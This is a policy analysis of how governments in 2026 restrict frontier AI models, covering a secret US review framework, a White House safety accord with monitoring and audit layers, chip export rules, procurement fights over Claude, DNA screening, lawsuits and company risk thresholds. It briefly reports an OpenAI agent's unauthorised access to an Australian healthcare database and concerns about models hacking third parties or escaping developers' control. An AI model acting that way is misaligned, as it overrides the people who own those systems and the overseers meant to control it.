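The administration finished its review framework in early August, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported, but kept it secret. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended White House briefings and described them to reporters.

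According to Axios' *Scoop* on those briefings, a covered frontier model is a closed model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. The government must keep any model it receives in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Various officials carry out the review, and no single office is in charge. This brings in more expertise, but it makes it harder for a company to know whose objections it must answer, or for Congress to know whom to question about a bad decision.

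Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Tests on a nearly finished model are more informative, because late training and new safeguards can change what users will be able to do with it. But late review is also more expensive, because it delays a finished product, whereas a review of an early version could run while the developer was still working on the model.

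The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them once they are released. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so these are the models for which early review matters most.

Excluding open-weight models has probably done little harm so far. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind the frontier in early December, so officials had usually seen similar abilities in a closed model first. Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models, and they probably wouldn't give them to the NSA for a month anyway. But if an American company trained an open-weight model at the frontier, it could publish the weights without any review under the framework, while a competitor with a safer closed model waited.

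Secrecy also puts some developers at a disadvantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observed that only big companies had read the rules and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A smaller company approaching the frontier can't plan its launch around terms it has never seen. For now this affects few companies, because those with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework.

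### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in stages from 3 September. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that OpenAI said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, so it was almost certainly the kind of model the framework was meant to cover. Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one of its founders thinks AGI* that it was also the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" cyber threshold, which Sol had not reached.

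Astra's staged release looked faster than Sol's, even though Astra was the more dangerous model by OpenAI's own measure. OpenAI began with select customers and planned to reach paying ChatGPT users and software developers within about a week.

One reasonable explanation is that the government may have had Astra for up to 30 days before September, which would have left less to check afterwards. Another is that Astra may be harder to jailbreak than Sol, as OpenAI said. But there is no clear public record of whether officials reviewed Astra under the framework, what they found, or whether they helped choose its first customers. The same is true of Google's Gemini 4, although Google has had a testing agreement with CAISI since May. Outsiders can't tell whether any reviews were thorough, or whether the government treated the two companies alike.

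### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement in May, did not sign this one.

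*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent the models from breaking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again. An independent board committee should oversee the process and make sure the company fixes any problems.

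The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
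| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

None of these terms limits access. A company could meet every deadline and still sell a model with Mythos's hacking skills to anyone willing to pay. The accord could affect access indirectly, for instance if an auditor found weak safeguards and the board delayed a release. But it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

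On paper, the accord is faster than legislation. It should put auditors into all six companies a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins in January 2028. But Illinois will require companies to publish their audit reports and can fine those that don't comply. The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

### The cost to American companies

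Some critics think even a light review is too much. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical risk firm Stratfor, warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models abroad. David Sacks made much the same complaint when Kimi K3 appeared in July.

The loss of sales is the more convincing part of this argument. In early December, the best open-weight model trailed the frontier by 93 days, and a 43-day wait would take up nearly half of that lead. During the wait, a foreign customer could adopt a Chinese model and build products on it. The problem is worse because the customer can't know when the American model will arrive.

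The effect on innovation is probably smaller. A developer waiting to sell a model can usually keep using it in its own research, and rivals can't copy the model by distillation before they can access it. But Axios reported that the August framework limits employees' access to a model during the review, without making clear whose employees. If the limit applies to the developer's own staff, a month's review would slow research as well as sales.

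GPT-5.6's 13-day preview was a reasonable delay if the testing improved the model's safeguards. It would be harder to justify if officials mainly wanted to control the customer list, since 20 customers could fix very little in that time.

### How voluntary is the review?

A White House official responded to Axios' story about the "green light" by saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

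Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. Its author, Adam Conner, argues that the administration now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that together these decisions amount to a licence. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. The Center is a liberal think tank that often opposes Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation made the same charge on the day GPT-5.6's preview began. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) described a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

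Companies differed in how much choice they had, and Anthropic had the least. To get the export controls lifted, it had made promises that included working with officials on future models. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises, so its cooperation was not voluntary in any ordinary sense.

OpenAI's case is less clear. It had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's models went offline, so some of its cooperation was probably voluntary. But it accepted a limited release that it openly disliked, two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market. Nobody can know whether it would have agreed otherwise. Google, Microsoft and xAI had the freest choice, since they signed their agreements in May, before Commerce took action against anyone. But they agreed only to testing, not to any limit on their customers.

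"De facto licensing" is not quite accurate either, because a proper licensing law would normally protect the applicant with published criteria, a deadline for the decision, a duty to give reasons and a right of appeal. OpenAI had none of these protections in June. Conner imagines the administration accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, rejecting its Democratic counterpart, and keeping both decisions secret. There is no evidence that officials have done anything like this, but no published rule would stop them.

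Conner does not oppose restrictions as such, and accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. He wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

No developer has yet openly refused to take part in the voluntary system. The Congressional Research Service warned that the order would leave gaps if a major developer declined. If a company with a model as good at hacking as Mythos announced that it would launch the next morning without a review, officials could let the launch go ahead, but then the framework would protect nobody. They could also send another export-control letter, relying on powers that no court has yet upheld for this purpose.

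## What other existing powers could governments use?

If a developer refused a voluntary review, officials could send another export-control letter or use existing powers over computing hardware, foreign transactions, government purchases, laboratory supplies and business practices. Legislators created most of these powers for other purposes, so each covers only part of the problem.

### Computing power

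Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and many developers rent them from cloud companies. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make these companies check their customers, as banks must. Microsoft had already suggested the idea, and Egan and Heim worked out how it could operate. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and can convert those hours into a total number of computing operations. For customers above a set total, they would verify identities, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile. The government could then tell the companies to refuse service.

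Governments can control access to AI chips more precisely when companies rent them out through the cloud than when they sell them. A cloud company can cut off a customer halfway through a training run, but nobody can recall a chip after exporting it. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because those customers would turn to suppliers that the US government could not monitor.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report those training large models. It had not finished the rule when the administration changed a year later. Customer checks later became a condition of some chip exports. Under a January 2026 rule published in the Federal Register, applicants for certain licences must show that the buyer will screen remote users, and must list users based in or controlled from China, Russia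 and six other places.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been avoiding the limits on buying American chips by renting them in other countries' data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Because the rule controls the shipment of chips for a particular use, Commerce doesn't have to argue that using a computer remotely is itself an export, an argument that was the weak point in its case against Fable 5.

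"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. At typical efficiency, that many chips would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶, the threshold in the American state laws. The rule therefore affects companies much smaller than a frontier developer. It also counts the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one large customer between two connected buildings.

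The rule doesn't appear to cover chips that never leave the United States. BIS (2026) described its target as data centres in third countries. More importantly, it restricts customers by nationality, regardless of what their models can do. It also does little to restrict models that are already public, because a few dozen chips are enough to run even a very large one. Its main value as an interim measure is indirect. If Chinese developers take longer to train an open-weight model that matches the best American one, defenders get a longer head start, although Chinese developers could recover some of that time with domestic chips.

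### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. The president can act very quickly, since neither Congress nor an agency has to approve the declaration beforehand.

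Presidents have already used the Act on AI. Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A president could try to go further and forbid Americans to do business with a developer such as Moonshot. That would cut off its paid service in the United States, but people who had downloaded the weights could keep using them, and the Act's exemption for informational materials might protect their publication. The Act is even weaker against an American developer selling to Americans, because the sale may involve no foreign interest. The Supreme Court rejected the administration's emergency tariffs in February 2026, so judges will probably look harder at any new use of the Act.

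The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to purely domestic business. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders, direct scarce materials and services to defence needs, and demand information from companies. President Biden used this last power in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. A lower threshold of 10²³ applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

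President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. While the order was in force, officials learned about dangerous models earlier than they otherwise would have, but it gave them no power to stop a release.

The government has also considered using the Act to loosen a developer's restrictions. In February 2026, Amodei said publicly that the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, had threatened to use it to force Anthropic to remove safeguards from its models. Congress designed the Act to obtain goods from companies, so it is better suited to such a demand than to a ban. To block a release, the government would have to persuade a court that keeping a product off the market is a way of allocating it.

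### Government purchasing

A government can set conditions on the models it buys and refuse to buy from developers that reject them. In the United States, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 also lets an agency exclude a supplier from its own systems and from the work its contractors do for it. The agency's head must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to reduce a "supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The statute defines this as the risk that someone could sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to spy on its users or disrupt its operation.

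The Department of War used this power against Anthropic after their dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of the litigation, Hegseth demanded on 24 February 2026 that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of its models within three days, and the company refused. He made the formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

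A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that the department had relied on two statutes and that the cases went to different courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the designation under the older statute, which covers military procurement. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reported that she also halted a presidential order telling every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. She wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command.

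On 25 September, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation under the 2018 Act in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could doubt whether Claude would work when needed, because Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. He held that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its political views. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, and Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably rehear the case.

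If the ruling stands, an agency can treat a developer's own safeguards as a security risk. The technology trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that this widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The ruling also gives developers a financial reason to drop restrictions that the military dislikes. A future administration could instead use its purchasing to encourage safeguards, for instance by buying only from developers that vet users of their strongest hacking tools. Either way, the power extends only to government work. The public could still use Claude during the litigation over it.

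### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A person who gets the design of a virus from an AI model still has to make it. Laboratories usually order the DNA from specialist companies, which assemble it chemically from a sequence that the customer sends. A company that screens its orders generally works in four steps:

1. **Sequence check.** Software divides the order into short stretches and compares each one with databases of known organisms and toxins.
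2. **Expert review.** If a stretch matches a dangerous pathogen more closely than any harmless organism, a biologist examines it.
3. **Customer check.** The company confirms who the customer is, where the customer works and why the order is legitimate.
4. **Decision.** The company fills the order or refuses it, and may report a suspicious customer to the authorities.

Screening works whichever model supplied the design, so it still helps after a developer has published a model's weights. Companies that screen orders can also update their software as new threats appear. The burden on legitimate users is small, because most researchers never order anything that resembles a dangerous pathogen.

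American law on screening has been unsettled. A 2024 federal framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In October 2026, the shortest stretch of DNA that those companies had to check was due to fall from 200 letters to 50. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials, in Executive Order 14292, to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, no federal statute required every American supplier to screen, though many did so voluntarily. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced early that year would require screening, as would the EU Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025.

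Voluntary screening has had serious gaps. In an FBI-approved test, the MIT researchers Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt (2024) ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Attackers can also split an order between companies or buy a benchtop machine that makes DNA.

Another problem is that AI can redesign a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that existing screening software missed many such designs. After its developers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The remaining 3% matters because an attacker needs only one design to get through. Even so, a legal duty to screen would probably do more to reduce the risk from open-weight models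 than any restriction on the models themselves. It would do nothing about hacking or chemical weapons, because neither requires DNA.

### Lawsuits against developers

Someone harmed by an AI model can sue its developer for negligence or for selling a defective product. The risk of paying damages gives developers a reason to restrict dangerous functions before any statute requires it. But damages come after the harm, and when a criminal misuses a model, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the injury. A catastrophe could also cost more than any company could pay. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

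Plaintiffs have therefore begun asking judges to stop harm in advance. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), a Reuters report, describes three such efforts:

| Plaintiffs | Sued | Main accusation | Limit sought on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026 | OpenAI | It misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and harmed children | No new models without outside oversight |
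| Eight states, October 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values |
| Public Citizen and three other non-profits, November 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division | Unfair business practices and public nuisance | No further development of the most advanced models |

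The non-profits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices the non-profits call unlawful. One is deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, and two concern systems that hack third parties or can escape their developers' control. The other two are developing AI that improves itself and developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. As evidence, the complaint cites warnings from executives and the incidents of 2026, including an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database.

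The break-ins give the plaintiffs better evidence than predictions alone would. But private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property of their own. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to fight a practice, so the non-profits may be able to meet it too. A judge would also have to decide which models count as the most advanced, and supervise five companies' research without a technical agency to help. By 13 November no court had ruled on the complaint.

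Florida's lawsuit may already have had an effect. The state asked for its order in September, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI then disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. That is a substantial restriction, but the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused it, since the company was also dealing with the summer's break-ins.

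Lawsuits can also discourage restraint. Tanaka (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact*, describes a federal suit by four subscribers who accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI progress. If they win, developers will find it riskier to coordinate a pause. A clear exemption from competition law would remove that risk, but only a legislature can provide one.

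### Limits in American constitutional and administrative law

Any American power to restrict a model may conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how these rules might apply to AI.

They think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, which are instructions to a machine that no human can read as ideas. It probably does protect training algorithms, because engineers write, discuss and learn from them. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and the courts that heard the case treated its source code as speech. A model's answers are probably protected too, either because they are the user's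 speech or because the public has a right to receive information.

How much the government must prove depends on what it restricts. Mark and Scher's analysis suggests these tests, assuming that the First Amendment applies at all:

| Restriction | Likely legal category | What the government would need |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to release a model | Administrative prior restraint | Clear standards, a prompt decision, court review and the burden of justifying a refusal |
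| Ban on publishing AI research | Classic prior restraint | Proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
| Required filter on certain subjects, such as making pathogens | Content-based rule | A compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule |
| Limit on what software does, whatever ideas it expresses | Content-neutral rule | An important interest that the rule substantially serves |

The test for banning publication comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government did win a temporary order in 1979 against a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

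A licensing law is easier to defend because it can include the required protections. Mark and Scher also rely on a 2010 Supreme Court decision that upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful negotiation, although the government had not shown that an attack was imminent. By analogy, the government might be able to restrict a model that helps people make biological weapons before anyone has used it to make one. But a safety test that also suppressed lawful political answers would be harder to defend, and developers don't fully understand the side effects of safety training.

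Lutnick's June order to Anthropic gave no reason or standard, which is a weakness under the requirements for a licence. A court order freezing AI development, as the non-profits want, would be even riskier. Injunctions against speech are classic prior restraints, so the outcome could depend on whether the judge saw model development as speech or as conduct. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's answers are speech, so all of these predictions are uncertain.

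Administrative law also limits what agencies can do. An agency has only the powers Congress has given it, and the major questions doctrine, which Legion LegalTech invoked against the June order, limits how broadly it can interpret them. Since 2024 judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing system for AI would need a new law. Even under such a law, the agency would normally have to publish a draft rule, consider public comments and explain its choices, which can take longer than developing the next model.

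Congress has exempted export rules from most of these steps. Commerce's November rule on remote use of chips took effect the day it was published, with 60 days for comments afterwards. This exemption helps explain why officials use export law when they want to act quickly, even when the danger does not come mainly from exports.

### China's Interim Measures

China wrote temporary rules specifically for AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services with six other agencies in July 2023. The rules took effect that August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's launch.

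China's interim measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, providers must complete this registration before launching a chatbot to the public, and officials may test the model themselves. Providers must stop users from breaking the law, suspending their access if necessary, and report them. Regulators can suspend a Chinese service or have a foreign one blocked.

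A technical standard from February 2024 made the assessment more concrete. Providers had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. A model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The 5% limit is a sensible protection for legitimate users, and none of the American state laws contains anything like it. However, most of the 31 risks concern matters such as political content, discrimination and privacy, so a model could pass while being very good at finding software flaws.

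By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered with the national regulator. The government then built further rules on the Interim Measures. Labels on AI-generated content became compulsory in September 2025, a national standard replaced the 2024 technical document that November, and an amended Cybersecurity Law with a provision on AI took effect in January 2026. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a comprehensive AI law, but the 2025 plan did not. The Interim Measures are still the core of the system more than three years after they took effect.

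The biggest gap in China's rules for dangerous capabilities is that they cover only services offered to the Chinese public. They exempt research and internal use, and they appear not to cover a company that only publishes model weights for developers abroad. As a result, they did not keep models such as Kimi K3 from spreading worldwide.

Export controls could fill part of this gap. On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. By contrast, the US Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 in June. The Chinese commerce ministry said that most AI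 technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, while new open-source exports would get a simplified licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reported that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. If Beijing applied the licence strictly, it could delay the next open-weight model with advanced hacking skills and give defenders everywhere more time. If it approved such releases routinely, American restrictions would keep losing their effect within months.

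## Where are the thresholds set now, and by whom?

Whichever power a government uses to restrict AI models, it has to decide which models to restrict. The usual method is a threshold, a level set in advance at which a model needs stronger safeguards or tighter access. AI companies wrote most of the thresholds now in use, and they judge whether their own models have crossed them.

### Computing power, capability and risk

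A threshold can be based on the computing power used to train a model, on what the finished model can do, or on the harm people expect from it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that these measures serve different purposes and cannot replace one another.

A compute threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the American state laws, is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts. A regulator can therefore identify a model months before anyone can test it. But computation is a poor guide to danger. A model trained mostly on novels can use as much computation as one trained on virology papers, and a developer with better methods can produce a dangerous capability while staying below the threshold. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter. OpenAI keeps two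 sets of rules for a similar reason. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, depends on the compute thresholds in the law, while the company's own safety framework does not.

A capability threshold is based on an ability that testers can look for, such as writing working exploits. This is closer to what people fear, and a test result is more reliable than an estimate of future harm. But the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what else they need, and how well society has prepared. Companies setting their early thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to disaster and gave less thought to how likely that was. Koessler and colleagues warn that this can make a threshold too strict. It can also lead a company to tolerate, for example, much more risk from hacking than from biology without deciding to.

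A risk threshold limits harm directly, by stating how likely and how severe it is allowed to be. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. A limit expressed in deaths or dollars lets a company apply the same standard to the risks from hacking and from biological weapons. It also lets the company choose the cheapest safeguards that work. If the company sets the limit before it has a model to sell, it will have a harder time arguing later that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

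The risk is hard to estimate because there have been few incidents to learn from. Estimates therefore rest on modelling and expert opinion. Companies know most about their models, while governments know most about potential attackers. A company that wants to release a model can also understate the risk, and outsiders would struggle to prove it.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm and finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold against which the company tests its models. The risk estimate should inform the decision but not settle it, at least until such estimates become more reliable.

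### A worked example

Suppose that 50 people a year attempt a certain kind of biological attack with the tools they already have, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years on average. A new model would raise each person's chance. How far it may do so depends on how many more successes society is willing to accept:

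> Largest acceptable multiplier = 1 + (extra successes accepted per year ÷ successes expected without the model)

If society accepts one more success per century (0.01 a year), the annual total may rise from 0.05 to 0.06, so the model may multiply each person's chance of success by at most 1.2. If society accepts one more per decade (0.1 a year), the total may rise to 0.15 and the multiplier to 3.

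Evidence can supply the first two numbers, at least in principle. Intelligence agencies can estimate how many people are trying, and experiments can give some idea of their chances. But whether to accept 0.01 more successes or 0.1 is a value judgement about how much the model's benefits are worth, and how much danger it is fair to impose on people who may never use it.

The result is just as sensitive to the evidence:

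| Extra successes accepted per year | Largest multiplier if 50 people attempt an attack | Largest multiplier if 500 people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |

Underestimating the number of attackers by a factor of ten loosens the threshold as much as accepting ten times the risk. A company could therefore announce a strict risk limit but still get a lenient threshold by choosing a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having outsiders check the estimates, or asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack so that no single assessor controls the overall estimate.

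The example also shows how effective safeguards have to be. Suppose the model would triple the chance of success for any attacker it helps, but its filters keep nine in ten attackers from getting that help. The average chance of success then rises by a factor of 1.2, which just meets the stricter limit. Under the looser limit, the company could release the same model without filters. A model can also lead people to attempt attacks who would not otherwise have tried. In this example, ten more attackers would use up the whole allowance of 0.01, even if the model made none of them more likely to succeed.

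### Choosing the acceptable level

Whoever sets a threshold first has to decide what period and place it covers. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's business cycle but would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop. A limit on harm in one country would make little sense for a service with users worldwide.

Regulators in other industries have set their risk thresholds mainly by looking at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, by copying another industry, or by weighing costs against benefits. Copying is the most common method, but existing limits for disasters vary too widely to provide a clear threshold. One survey found that the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

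Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a proper cost-benefit analysis, because few industries offer comparable benefits. This is hard because a company's revenue is a poor measure of a scientific discovery's value. Someone also has to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing power they need. Whether the extra computing power is justified depends on how much risk the monitoring removes and how much the remaining risk matters.

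Companies already set thresholds each time they release a model, usually without stating them. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to define risk thresholds, because the public bears the risk.

### The thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The leading companies' safety frameworks began as what Anthropic (2026) calls conditional, or if-then, commitments. If a model shows a certain ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. Such a commitment requires little of the company until the ability appears, and the company makes it before it has a valuable product waiting. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months.

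The table gives the thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Uplift is how much more likely a person is to cause harm with a model than with the tools already available.

| Company | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Who judges the model |
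|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower: can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make a catastrophic weapon. Higher: can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts in making a novel one | No threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes one without human help | High: removes bottlenecks to attacks on a large scale. Critical: writes exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
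| Google | Gives people with low to medium resources uplift that causes "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause harm on that scale | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

Most surprisingly, Anthropic's policy does not define a level of hacking skill at which the company must restrict access to a model, even though it has restricted access to its Mythos models largely because of their hacking skills. Anthropic did not need a threshold to act, but without one, outsiders have no published standard for judging whether it restricted Mythos too much or is opening access too soon.

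Google's wording comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm. But Google gives no equivalent of the last number in the worked example, so a reader cannot tell whether one extra success per decade would be acceptable, or one per century. In April 2026 Google also added a lower biological level, for attacks that would do "significant but not severe harm", without giving a figure for either degree of harm.

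Anthropic is more specific about its higher biological threshold. The weapon must have the potential to do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The team using the model would have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the model would have to replace a specialist whose expertise is shared by perhaps a few hundred people in the world. Anthropic describes the attack it fears but does not say how likely it must be before the company considers the risk too high.

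The biological thresholds also fix the baseline for comparison. At the higher threshold, Anthropic compares its models with the best models of 2023. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Google uses a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline prevents the standard from loosening with every release. If each new model were allowed to raise the risk by 20% over the last one, four releases would double it, even though every model had passed.

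Crossing a threshold has different consequences at each company. OpenAI does not release a model at its High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it requires such safeguards even during development for a model at the Critical level. Google requires a safety case, which is an argument that the risk has fallen to an acceptable level. Anthropic promises to maintain at least a set of protections called ASL-3, which include filters against help with weapons and security for the model's weights, but it no longer promises everything it thinks the danger requires. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy turned some of the company's own commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

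### Who can move a threshold

Companies can change these thresholds themselves, and they often do. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly. Google reviews its framework at least once a year and submits changes to its corporate governance bodies.

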